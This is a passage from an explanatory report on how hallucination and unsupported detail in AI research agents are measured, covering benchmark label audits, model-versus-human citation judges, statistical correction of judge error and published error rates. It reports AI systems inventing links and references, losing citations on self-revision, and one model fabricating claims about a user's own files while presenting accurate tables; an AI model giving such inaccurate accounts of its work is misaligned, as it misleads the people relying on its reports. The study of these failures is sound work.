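| Round | Challenger | Known-answer claims labelled correctly | Claims that needed expert work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% | 621 |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 247 |
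| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 |

The three audit rounds together took about a third of the experts' total time.

The students usually corrected their answers when the model was right and kept them when it was wrong. In a breakdown of their decisions, whose totals match the first audit round, the student had at first been wrong and the model right on 40 claims, and the students corrected 32 of them. On 23 other claims the student had been right and the model wrong, and the students switched to the model's answer on only four. Some of the improvement may have come from looking at a claim again, with or without a model's help.

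The procedure also misses errors that the challenger shares with the current label, because an audit begins only when the two disagree. The breakdown includes 16 claims on which both the student and the model were wrong, and none of those labels improved.

#### Whether the labels drift towards the model

The main objection to audit-then-score is that revising labels in response to a model's challenges may bias them towards that model. Whenever an auditor accepts a challenge, the label changes to the model's verdict. If the auditor accepts a persuasive but wrong challenge, the labels shift in the model's favour, and no step in the same round shifts them the other way. The model is then scored against labels it helped to revise.

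This affects the paper's main comparison, because DeepFact-Eval was the challenger in two of the three rounds and GPT-Researcher, the best competing research agent, was the challenger in none. DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 was 83.4% accurate on the final labels, and GPT-Researcher was 69.1% accurate. The gap is large enough that DeepFact-Eval is probably better, but how much better is uncertain.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that revisions could tune the benchmark to a model's reasoning style or search habits. They plan to keep monitoring accuracy on the hidden claims, bring experts back once revisions exceed 5% of the labels, and publish each version separately so that scores remain comparable. The hidden claims are a good safeguard because their answers do not come from any challenger. But 84% of them are planted errors, so a drift towards rejecting sound claims would barely change accuracy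 on them. Adding more supported claims to the hidden set would fix this.

Evaluators need the same care when they use a model to find mistakes in someone else's labels. On SciFact, a benchmark of scientific claims, DeepFact-Eval matched 84.6% of the labels. After the researchers reviewed the disagreements, they raised its estimated accuracy to 94.7%. Some of the labels were clearly wrong, but a review limited to disagreements can only raise a checker's score. If the checker and the benchmark had both misjudged a claim, the checker's answer still counted as correct.

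### Human and model judges of citation support

The largest comparison of human and model judges comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where research groups test their systems on shared tasks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) provides the human judges. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared these judges with GPT-4o on about 10,900 answer sentences, each paired with the first passage it cited. Both the human judges and GPT-4o rated whether the passage gave the sentence full, partial or no support.

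When people labeled the pairs from scratch, GPT-4o gave the same label 56% of the time. Most of the disagreement came from GPT-4o being more lenient. It found no support in 18% of the pairs, while people found none in 35%. When people saw GPT-4o's label and could change it, agreement rose to 72%. The two conditions used different topics, which may explain part of the rise, but 16 points is still a good reason to hide the judge's label from the people testing it.

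An independent person judged 537 of the disagreements between GPT-4o and the NIST judge without seeing either label. In the pairs that people had labelled from scratch, the independent judge agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the NIST judge 31% of the time. The human judges had sometimes overlooked support in the middle or at the end of a passage. GPT-4o sometimes ignored the end of a sentence, or labelled a claim partially supported when it only shared the passage's theme.

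These percentages cover only cases in which the two judges disagreed, so they do not measure either judge's overall accuracy. They also depend on one person's standards. A second model, Llama 3.1 405B, agreed with GPT-4o much more than the independent person did, with a kappa of 0.60 compared with 0.29. Two models may agree because they make the same mistakes, so a second model cannot replace the human labels.

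The TREC study showed people only GPT-4o's label, which encourages agreement, while DeepFact's challengers provided evidence that an expert could examine. This difference explains why the two seem to give opposite advice about showing people a model's verdict. An evaluator can combine the approaches by collecting blind labels first and then showing the judge's evidence to the person who settles disagreements. The blind labels should stay on record, since the revised ones may favour the judge.

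#### Reliable rankings and unreliable rates

In the 2024 track, GPT-4o and the human judges ranked the competing systems in similar orders. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, report the same for a newer model, GPT-OSS 120B, on 17 longer questions. They conclude that the model is a reliable substitute for human judges when ranking whole systems.

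The model judge nevertheless gave higher scores than the human judges did. The scores are weighted precision, which gives a citation 1 point for full support and 0.5 for partial support. The top system scored 0.84 with human judges and 0.95 with the model. The gap also varied widely between systems. One scored 0.78 with people and 0.82 with the model, while another scored 0.49 and 0.80, so the model rated the two systems almost equally even though people found a large difference. A judge can rank most systems correctly and still misjudge how much of a particular system's text is unsupported.

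### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

If an evaluator knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity, the flagged rate can be corrected. Let *π* be the true share of unsupported claims. The judge flags some of these correctly and some supported claims by mistake:

flagged rate = sensitivity × *π* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *π*)

Solving for *π* gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

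Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models. For a judge with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%, a flagged rate of 12% gives:

(0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.80 = 8.75%

With 5% flagged, the estimate is zero, because this judge would flag 5% of claims even if every one were supported. The distortion is worst at low rates:

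| True rate | Rate this judge flags |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 2% | 6.6% |
| 8.75% | 12% |
| 25% | 25% |
| 50% | 45% |

If the judge flagged only 3% of claims, the formula would give a negative number. An evaluator could report this as zero, but should first check whether the error rates apply to these claims. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of supported claims is very unlikely to flag only 3% of a large set. Its specificity is probably higher on these claims than in validation, perhaps because these claims are easier to check.

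#### How many labels a correction needs

The correction also adds uncertainty, since sensitivity and specificity are estimates. In the example above, people labelled 400 of 10,000 claims. The table compares the approximate 95% margins of error for three ways of using 400 labels, assuming the true rate is 8.75% and errors are independent.

| Method | Margin |
|---|---|
| Label 200 flagged and 200 passed claims, then weight the results | ±1.7 points |
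| Label 400 random claims and ignore the judge | ±2.8 points |
| Measure sensitivity and specificity on 80 unsupported and 320 supported claims, then use the formula | ±3.0 points |

For a single set of reports, weighting the sample is therefore the best choice. It gives (744 + 132)/10,000, or 8.76%, without the formula. The formula does slightly worse here than using no judge at all. On Chatbot Arena, a benchmark in which people compare two models' answers, Lee and colleagues similarly found that none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than human labels alone.

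The third row uses four supported claims for every unsupported one because most of the uncertainty at low rates comes from specificity. An even split would widen the margin to about ±3.6 points.

The formula is more useful for applying an earlier validation to new reports. In the example, 62% of flagged claims were truly unsupported. That share would fall to 26% in reports where only 2% of claims are unsupported, so the old weights would be wrong. The formula remains valid if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, which they can even when the true rate changes.

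However, the judge's sensitivity and specificity may differ for another system. Suppose 9% of system A's claims are unsupported and 6% of system B's, but B paraphrases its sources more freely, so the judge's specificity is 95% for A and 90% for B. With a sensitivity of 85% for both, the judge flags 12.2% of A's claims and 14.5% of B's. Correcting both with A's figures gives 9% for A and 11.9% for B, which makes the better system look worse. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, demonstrates such a reversal with real data and warns that the wrong answer can come with high apparent confidence. The uneven gaps in the TREC scores suggest that citation checks carry this risk too. An evaluator who compares systems should therefore label a sample from each.

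### Typical faults and their signs

A judge's overall error rate does not show why it makes errors. Many errors come from the text the judge was given, and these are often easy to fix.

| Fault | Effect on the rate of unsupported claims | Signs |
|---|---|---|
| The checker cut off the end of a page. | Too high | Flagged claims cluster on long pages, and the judge accepts many of them when it gets the full text. |
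| The page changed after the agent read it. | Too high or too low | The verdict on the live page differs from the verdict on the saved copy. |
| A table or PDF lost its structure in conversion. | Too high | Most flagged claims contain figures, and the converted text has numbers without row or column names. |
| The judge relied on its own memory. | Usually too low | The judge accepts well-known facts even when the source is blank, or cannot quote a passage for them. |
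| The judge favoured its own model family. | Too low for that family | The ranking changes when a judge from another family repeats the work. |

Checkers that read only short extracts can reject many supported claims because they miss the relevant text. On DeepFact's benchmark, SAFE accepted 40.6% of the supported claims and VeriScore 37.0%, while DeepFact-Eval, which searches whole documents for details, accepted 88.2%. Huang and colleagues explain that the extract-based checkers often label a claim "unsupported" when their search fails. Their high rates of "unsupported" verdicts would then be partly due to failed searches.

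Errors in converting a source to text can make a correct detail look invented. Suppose the council's accounts are a PDF with a column headed "Cost (£ million)" and a row reading "Library, 4.0". If the conversion drops the heading, the judge receives only "Library, 4.0" and may reject a correct price of £4 million. A reviewer can spot this quickly in the original PDF, so it helps to give human labellers that file as well as the converted text.

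A checker can also misread an agent's logs. *AgenticFinBench* tells its auditor that an empty output field does not prove that a tool returned nothing, because the result may be in a later message. It also tells the auditor to distinguish cases where a completed search found no support from cases where it could not finish the search or could not read the material. The published results count all three as ungrounded. Reporting the unfinished and unreadable cases separately would show how much of the ungrounded rate comes from gaps in the check.

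Changing a fact in the source can show whether a judge, like a writer, is relying on memory. A judge that still accepts the original fact has not relied on the source. *AgenticFinBench* instructs its auditor to treat its own memory only as a lead, but the model may not comply. Thakur and colleagues suspect that some human judges also relied on memory, marking sentences as fully supported because they knew the topic, although the passage contained no support.

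The best way to test whether a judge favours models from its own family is to compare its scores with those of a judge from an unrelated family. *AgenticFinBench* used a DeepSeek model to score the rubrics, and four of the 18 configurations also used DeepSeek. The researchers therefore had MiMo-V2.6, from a family that was not in the comparison, score 100 of the questions again. The estimated advantage for DeepSeek's configurations was 0.11 points out of 100, with a 95% interval from −0.87 to 0.63, so any favouritism in the rubric scores was small. The test did not cover the claim audit, which used another DeepSeek model. A similar check would show whether that model is more lenient towards claims from its own family.

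## What the published measurements found

Published error rates for research agents range from 0.03% to 97.5%. The lowest is the share of GPT-6 Astra's claims that *AgenticFinBench* counted as hallucinated, and the highest is the share of Perplexity's statements that *DeepTRACE* counted as unsupported. Much of the range comes from what researchers counted and which tasks they set. The age of the systems also matters, because developers have since replaced most of the agents studied.

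### Tasks chosen because they cause errors

DeepHalluBench gives the most direct figures for fabrication, because Zhan and colleagues checked claims against everything the agent was known to have retrieved, but its figures describe hard tasks. The researchers started with 322 candidates: 130 search tasks from Mind2Web2, 100 report requests from ReportEval and 92 short-answer questions from BrowseComp. They ran two open-source agents on all of them, scored the runs for four kinds of fault and kept the 25 tasks from each source with the worst average scores. This left 75 tasks, roughly the worst quarter of the pool. The other 25 of the benchmark's 100 tasks are questions the researchers made unanswerable.

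The selection also favoured obscure subjects. Three quarters of the few candidates on geography and the environment made it into the benchmark, while candidates on science and technology were selected at a low rate.

Six other agents then worked through the 100 tasks:

| Agent | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 22.0% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 22.0% |
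| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 22.1% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 22.8% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | 27.7% |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 32.0% |

Four of the six agents had almost the same total of fabricated and misattributed claims, and differed mainly in the proportion of each. OpenAI's agent fabricated about twice as many claims as it misattributed, while Perplexity's misattributed more than it fabricated.

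Differences of one or two percentage points in fabrication rate mean little. In tests on labelled claims, Zhan and colleagues' claim checker correctly judged 95.2% of those based on Wikipedia and 87.3% of those from scientific papers. Errors at those rates could account for a large part of a 10% fabrication rate.

Two people also audited the whole procedure on 20 separate traces. They found discrepancies in 71% of the items they reviewed in the first round, and in about 4% after three rounds of changes to the judge's prompts. The researchers seem to have refined the prompts on the same traces, so the error rate on new traces is probably higher.

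The rates in the table combine results from 50 short-answer questions and 50 tasks that called for a report. Fabrication was more common on the short-answer questions, and misattribution was more common on the report tasks because reports have many more citations. So for reports alone, the fabrication rates would generally be lower than in the table and the misattribution rates higher. Figures in the paper's first version, from January 2026, differ from these because the researchers later changed the selection of tasks.

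### Questions without an answer

Zhan and colleagues made questions unanswerable by changing one detail, such as a date or a person's attribute, so that nothing met all the conditions. They spent about half an hour on each question confirming that it had no answer. An agent given such a question should report that it found no answer.

The paper gives the share of unanswerable questions that each agent correctly declined, and the share of all 50 short-answer questions that it declined. Subtracting one count from the other shows how often it declined questions that did have an answer:

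| Agent | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined | Answerable questions answered correctly | Wrong answers, all 50 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0% | 28% | 12% | 80% |
| Grok | 8% | 12% | 24% | 78% |
| OpenAI | 28% | 16% | 28% | 64% |
| Perplexity | 32% | 52% | 16% | 50% |
| Qwen | 72% | 48% | 0% | 40% |
| Salesforce | 80% | 80% | 0% | 20% |

The subtracted figures are approximate because the researchers counted a question as correct if either of an agent's two attempts at it was right. But the two attempts differed on at most three questions for any agent.

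Salesforce's agent had the best score on unanswerable questions, but it declined answerable questions at the same rate, so its score isn't evidence that it could tell them apart. Gemini declined seven questions, all of them answerable. Only OpenAI's and Qwen's agents declined unanswerable questions more often than answerable ones.

BrowseComp's answers are hard to find, so an agent that declines an answerable question may be correctly reporting that its searches turned up nothing. The last column is the most relevant to unsupported detail, because a wrong answer usually means that the agent claimed more than its evidence supported. By that measure, Gemini and Grok were the worst of the six agents and Salesforce's was the best, although it found no correct answers.

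### Links to pages that never existed

An invented web address is the easiest kind of fabrication to detect, since nobody has to judge what a page means. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, which Delip Rao, Eric Wong and Chris Callison-Burch published in April 2026, checks about 23,000 links in reports that ten systems wrote for DeepResearch Bench. A program tried to open each link and, if the link was dead, looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. The researchers classified a dead link as hallucinated if the archive had no copy, since a copy would show that the link had once led to a real page.

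Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of links were dead, and 3% to 13% had apparently never existed. Rao and colleagues call their estimates lower bounds, partly because they did not count pages that blocked their program. But many real pages were never saved in the archive, and if one of those disappears, the method counts its address as invented. The true rate of invented links could therefore be lower or higher than the estimates.

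The paper reports that research agents invent links more often than ordinary models with a search tool, at 10.7% compared with 4.8%. The results for each company do not support that as a general rule:

| Company | Research agent | Models with a search tool |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 13.3% | 4.6% and 4.8% |
| OpenAI | 3.5% | 5.4% to 8.8% |
| Anthropic | Not tested | 3.0% and 3.2% |

Google's agent invented links almost three times as often as Google's search models, while OpenAI's agent invented them less often than any of OpenAI's search models. The combined figure for agents is high because Google's agent supplied 73% of the links. Its reports averaged about 15 invented links out of 113, compared with between one and two out of 41 for OpenAI's agent.

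Dead links also hint at how a system finds its sources. For four of OpenAI's search models, none of the dead links had an archived copy, which suggests the models wrote those addresses without retrieving them. For OpenAI's research agent, about 65% of dead links had once worked. An agent that cites pages from a slightly outdated search index would produce that pattern.

In a larger test, Rao and colleagues put questions from 32 fields to three newer models and collected 168,021 links. The share of dead links, including both invented links and ones that had once worked, ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in medicine, so an average over all subjects could badly mislead a doctor about how often the model's medical links are dead.

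#### Letting models check their links

The same researchers gave three models a tool that tests whether a link works, and let them correct their answers to 435 of the questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The improvement is real but smaller than those figures indicate. GPT-5.1's 0.6% seems to exclude another 1.8% of links that the tool classified as probably invented. The tool could not classify a further 19.7%, often because a site blocked it. When the researchers opened a sample of unclassified links from all three models in an ordinary browser, 11% were dead. If that share holds for GPT-5.1, about 4.6% of all its links were bad.

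GPT-5.1 also cited only 11 pages per question with the tool, compared with 46 in the main test, so it may have removed many doubtful links without finding better ones. The tool does not check whether a working link supports the claim beside it.

The tool helped only models that acted on its results. In an early trial, the small model GPT-5-nano kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged, sometimes through 14 rounds of correction. Of its final links, 7.5% did not work.

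### Citation errors by type

Most citation errors involve links that work. *LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025) gave 17 systems 100 research tasks written with expert help, then examined the citations of three strong performers on two kinds of task, market analysis and gathering information from many sources. A model with web access sorted the errors into dead links, links to irrelevant pages and claims that the cited page did not support.

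| System | Task | Dead links | Irrelevant pages | Unsupported claims | Total per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with search | Gathering information | 4.2 | 1.7 | 13.3 | 19.2 |
| Open Deep Research with GPT-5 | Gathering information | 5.0 | 5.2 | 19.7 | 29.9 |
| Grok-4 Deep Research | Gathering information | 6.8 | 6.8 | 33.4 | 47.0 |
| GPT-5 with search | Market analysis | 11.1 | 10.1 | 43.8 | 65.0 |
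| Grok-4 Deep Research | Market analysis | 6.3 | 6.4 | 61.5 | 74.2 |
| Open Deep Research with GPT-5 | Market analysis | 11.9 | 11.6 | 68.4 | 91.9 |

Unsupported claims made up between 66% and 83% of the errors in every row. All three systems made more errors in market analysis than in information gathering, perhaps because market analysis reports contain many figures, and many market figures are behind paywalls.

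These are counts per report, and they can't be turned into rates without the number of citations. The counting rule also inflates the totals. If a claim cites five pages and only one supports it, Wang and colleagues record four unsupported claims, even though the reader has a good source. A system that attaches several links to each sentence will therefore look worse than one that attaches a single link.

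Two of the systems used GPT-5. The model made more errors inside Open Deep Research, which divides the work among several agents, than when it searched and wrote alone. Handoffs between agents may have caused some of these errors, but the multi-agent reports may also have had more citations to get wrong.

The counts leave out facts without a citation. The benchmark scores those separately, from 0 to 100, and the score falls as a judge finds more statements that lack a source. Open Deep Research scored 77.2, GPT-5 scored 69.0, and OpenAI's o3 research agent scored 30.9.

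### When agents revise their own reports

In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a user asks an agent to check and fix its report, using the request "Please reflect on your current report and revise it." They also tested requests to add missing content and requests to change only the format. The questions came from three existing sets.

For the four agents that cite sources, the researchers measured the share of a report's claims that its own citations support, counting uncited claims as unsupported. The table gives the range of results across the three question sets, with changes in percentage points.

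| Agent | Share supported in first draft | Change after self-review | Change after a request for content | Change after a request about format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 46% to 62% | −3.5 to +0.3 | −6.8 to −1.7 | −2.6 to +2.7 |
| OpenAI (o4-mini) | 29% to 41% | −8.4 to −4.4 | −11.7 to −6.1 | −13.0 to −7.1 |
| Open Deep Research (GPT-4.1-mini) | 40% to 52% | −10.4 to −1.0 | −19.4 to −7.1 | −14.4 to −3.8 |
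| Perplexity Sonar | 56% to 65% | −59.1 to −48.1 | −21.9 to −3.9 | −32.6 to −27.1 |

Self-review did not clearly help any of the four agents. DR Tulu, an open model trained to write research reports, barely changed. Perplexity's agent had the best-supported drafts before self-review, but lost most of that support afterward.

Perplexity's score fell mainly because its reports lost their citations. After self-review, 68% of them had none, and a report without citations scores zero even if its text hasn't changed. If those reports were typical, the missing citations explain 38 to 44 points of the drop. This is still bad for readers, who can no longer check the claims in those reports, but the drop doesn't show that the agent invented 50% more of its content.

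When agents were asked to change a report's format, such as by adding bullet points or a summary, the share of supported claims fell on all three sets of questions for three of the four agents, even though these requests gave them no reason to change the facts. Agents seem to rewrite the whole report instead of changing a few lines, and each rewrite can lose a citation or add an unsupported detail.

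Chen, Li and colleagues then tried two remedies on a smaller set of 75 questions: having a model turn the request into a step-by-step editing plan, and having a separate model with a search tool make the changes. Both helped agents keep existing content, but neither reliably protected the citations. When the separate model added content to OpenAI's reports, the share of cited claims supported by their sources fell by 30.4 points, compared with 22.2 points when OpenAI's agent made the changes itself.

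These were small or old models, and newer ones may revise better. But a request to reflect gave the models no new evidence, whereas the link-checking tool gave them information they lacked. Wu's ClaimWriter likewise reduced hallucination by giving the writer claims tied to their sources.

### Developers' own figures

AI companies publish system cards, which describe a new model's tests and risks, and some include hallucination rates. The companies test newer models than most academic studies do, but they choose the questions and definitions.

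OpenAI released *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Aigazine, a news site, reports two error rates from OpenAI's tests. The tests used thousands of prompts designed to resemble ChatGPT conversations, and a model with web access judged the answers. *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post that relies on coverage by Mashable, gives a third set of rates and says they fall when the model can browse the web.

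| Model | Incorrect claims (Aigazine) | Responses with at least one major error (Aigazine) | "Hallucinations" (blog post) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% | 16.8% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% | 12.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% | 10.9% |

All these figures are second-hand. The 10.9% and 5.8% for GPT-5.2 may be the same measure without and with browsing, which would fit the blog's remark, but neither account confirms this. Even within one company's tests, the results depend on the measure. GPT-5.2's reported error rate is 0.8% by one measure and 10.9% by another, and GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 by both of Aigazine's measures but better by the blog's.

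None of the three columns measures unsupported detail, because the judge checked for false claims. The prompts also resembled ordinary conversations, which require less obscure information than DeepHalluBench does.

On questions that models had to answer from memory, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers, for a slightly lower net score. According to the summary *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Anthropic also tested the earlier Claude Mythos Preview for factual hallucination without web search or other tools. Such tests show how readily a model guesses when it has no evidence, which is relevant to an agent whose searches fail, but they don't measure how often an agent guesses when its searches succeed.

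Published figures can also depend on settings that users never see. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra gave the model's best score on each test across all effort settings, which control how long it works on a question. A user at a lower setting may therefore get worse results. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, told Fortune that the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) did not always properly explain how OpenAI had run its evaluations. OpenAI published the card on September 3 and corrected its scores on a set of health questions on September 22, because it had configured the earlier test wrongly.

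### Invented references in published papers

Laboratory tests cannot show how much invented material survives once people have read and edited a text. The best evidence on that comes from scientific papers, because a cited work either exists or does not. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. Their method has four steps:

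1. A program extracts the title from each reference and looks for it in two large databases of academic work. This step matches 95.1% of references.
2. A language model removes references to things other than academic works, such as news articles, and corrects titles that the program extracted badly. The share without a match falls to 1.54%.
3. The researchers look up the remaining titles on Google Scholar.
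4. They compare the share still unmatched with its level before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Typing errors and gaps in the databases existed then too, so only the increase counts as hallucination.

The unmatched share was stable until late 2022 and rose most steeply from the middle of 2024. By August 2025, the increase over the earlier level was:

| Collection | Share of references | Estimated number that month |
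|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social science and law) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (medical and biological journals) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The researchers estimate from these trends that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. This figure is approximate, partly because the data end in August and the researchers extrapolated the last four months. Almost two thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where they examined a 10% sample and apparently scaled up the result.

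The researchers consider the estimate conservative, with some reason. Their check accepts a title if several papers on Google Scholar have cited it, so an invented reference that enough authors copy will pass as real. They also found a growing number of works that appear on Google Scholar only as entries in other papers' reference lists. The method also checks only titles, so it cannot detect a real paper cited for a claim it does not contain, which they believe is more common.

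The invented references are spread across many papers, with a few in each. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1 points. This pattern fits authors who accept a model's list of references, most of them real, without checking each one. A few careless authors with wholly invented bibliographies could not produce it.

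Review removed few of the non-existent references. The researchers estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv got past its moderators. They also checked the journal versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and 85.3% of those references were still there.

This count provides little evidence about research agents because it cannot identify which program, if any, supplied a particular reference. Invented references are more common in papers whose wording shows more signs of AI use and in fields where AI use is heavier, but a chatbot working from memory would produce the same pattern as an agent that searched the web. Zhao, Wang and colleagues suggest that the rise in 2024 may reflect the arrival of AI search and research assistants, though wider use of ordinary chatbots could also explain it.

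The 0.39% figure understates how often models invent references, because authors found most of their references themselves and removed some of the bad ones that models gave them. If a tenth of the references on arXiv came from models, for example, an overall rate of 0.39% would mean that about 4% of those were invented, even after any checking by the authors.

### Accurate tables beside invented explanations

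A case from September 2026 shows how unsupported detail can escape a careful reader of a current model's work. Luis Sánchez, of the company Toryx, was writing a paper about AI agents with help from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, one of the models the paper tests. Sánchez (2026) reports in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* that on September 3 the model produced accurate tables from his result files but also made three claims that had no basis in those files. It misdescribed the purpose of one of his programs, stated that the paper had no test of questions requiring many linked steps, and drafted a hostile review based on a set of models it had not checked.

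Nothing in the tone suggested a problem, and the correct figures made the explanations around them more believable. Sánchez noticed that the model's account of the experiment was inconsistent and went back to the files, which are the evidence for the errors. When he challenged it, Fable 5 replied: "The tables were real; the fabrications were mine." That reply is not good evidence of how the errors arose, since a model can produce a plausible confession as easily as a plausible claim.

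Sánchez rightly does not estimate a rate from this single observation. The case also differs from the invented price of Harwick's library in two ways. The model was working with an author's own files, not researching the web, and it could have answered all three questions from those files, so a longer search would not have helped.

In the paper's main experiment, six current models, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, answered 41 financial questions using a folder of invented documents. They answered 83% to 89% correctly when the folder held only relevant documents, and 68% to 81% when it also held irrelevant ones. With the irrelevant documents included, the models gave 72% of their wrong answers with a stated confidence of at least 80 out of 100. That share fell to about 50% after a provisional correction for correct answers that the scoring program had marked as wrong. Sánchez measured wrong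 answers, not added details, but the result is a reason not to rely on a model's own confidence when deciding which claims to check.

### Why the rates cannot be ranked

*DeepTRACE* and DeepHalluBench ranked similar products from Perplexity and OpenAI in opposite orders. Of the six agents in DeepHalluBench, Perplexity's had the lowest fabrication rate and OpenAI's had the second-highest. Among the research modes in *DeepTRACE*, Perplexity's had the highest share of unsupported statements and OpenAI's had the lowest. One likely reason is that the studies checked reports against different evidence. *DeepTRACE* used the sources listed in the report, while DeepHalluBench's test for fabrication used everything the agent retrieved.

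The other published rates differ in at least as many ways:

| Source | Tasks | What the figure counts | Evidence set | Systems | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | 100 tasks, most of them chosen for causing errors | Share of claims, including those in intermediate notes | Cited pages, then everything retrieved | Six agents launched by 2025 | 10% to 15% fabricated, 7% to 21% misattributed |
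| Rao and colleagues | 100 research questions | Share of links | Whether the page opens or has an archived copy | Ten systems from 2024 and 2025 | 3% to 13% apparently invented |
| Wang and colleagues | Market analysis and information gathering | Errors per report | Cited pages | Three systems from 2025 | 19 to 92 errors |
| Chen, Li and colleagues | Research questions from three sets | Change in the share of all claims supported | Cited pages | Four agents, mostly with small or old models | From +0.3 to −59.1 points after self-review |
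| Aigazine, on OpenAI's tests | Prompts like ordinary ChatGPT conversations | Share of claims that are false | Open web | GPT-5.2 Thinking, December 2025 | 0.8% |
| Zhao, Wang and colleagues | Papers that people wrote and posted or published | Share of references, above the level before ChatGPT | Academic databases and Google Scholar | Unknown | 0.2% to 1.9% |
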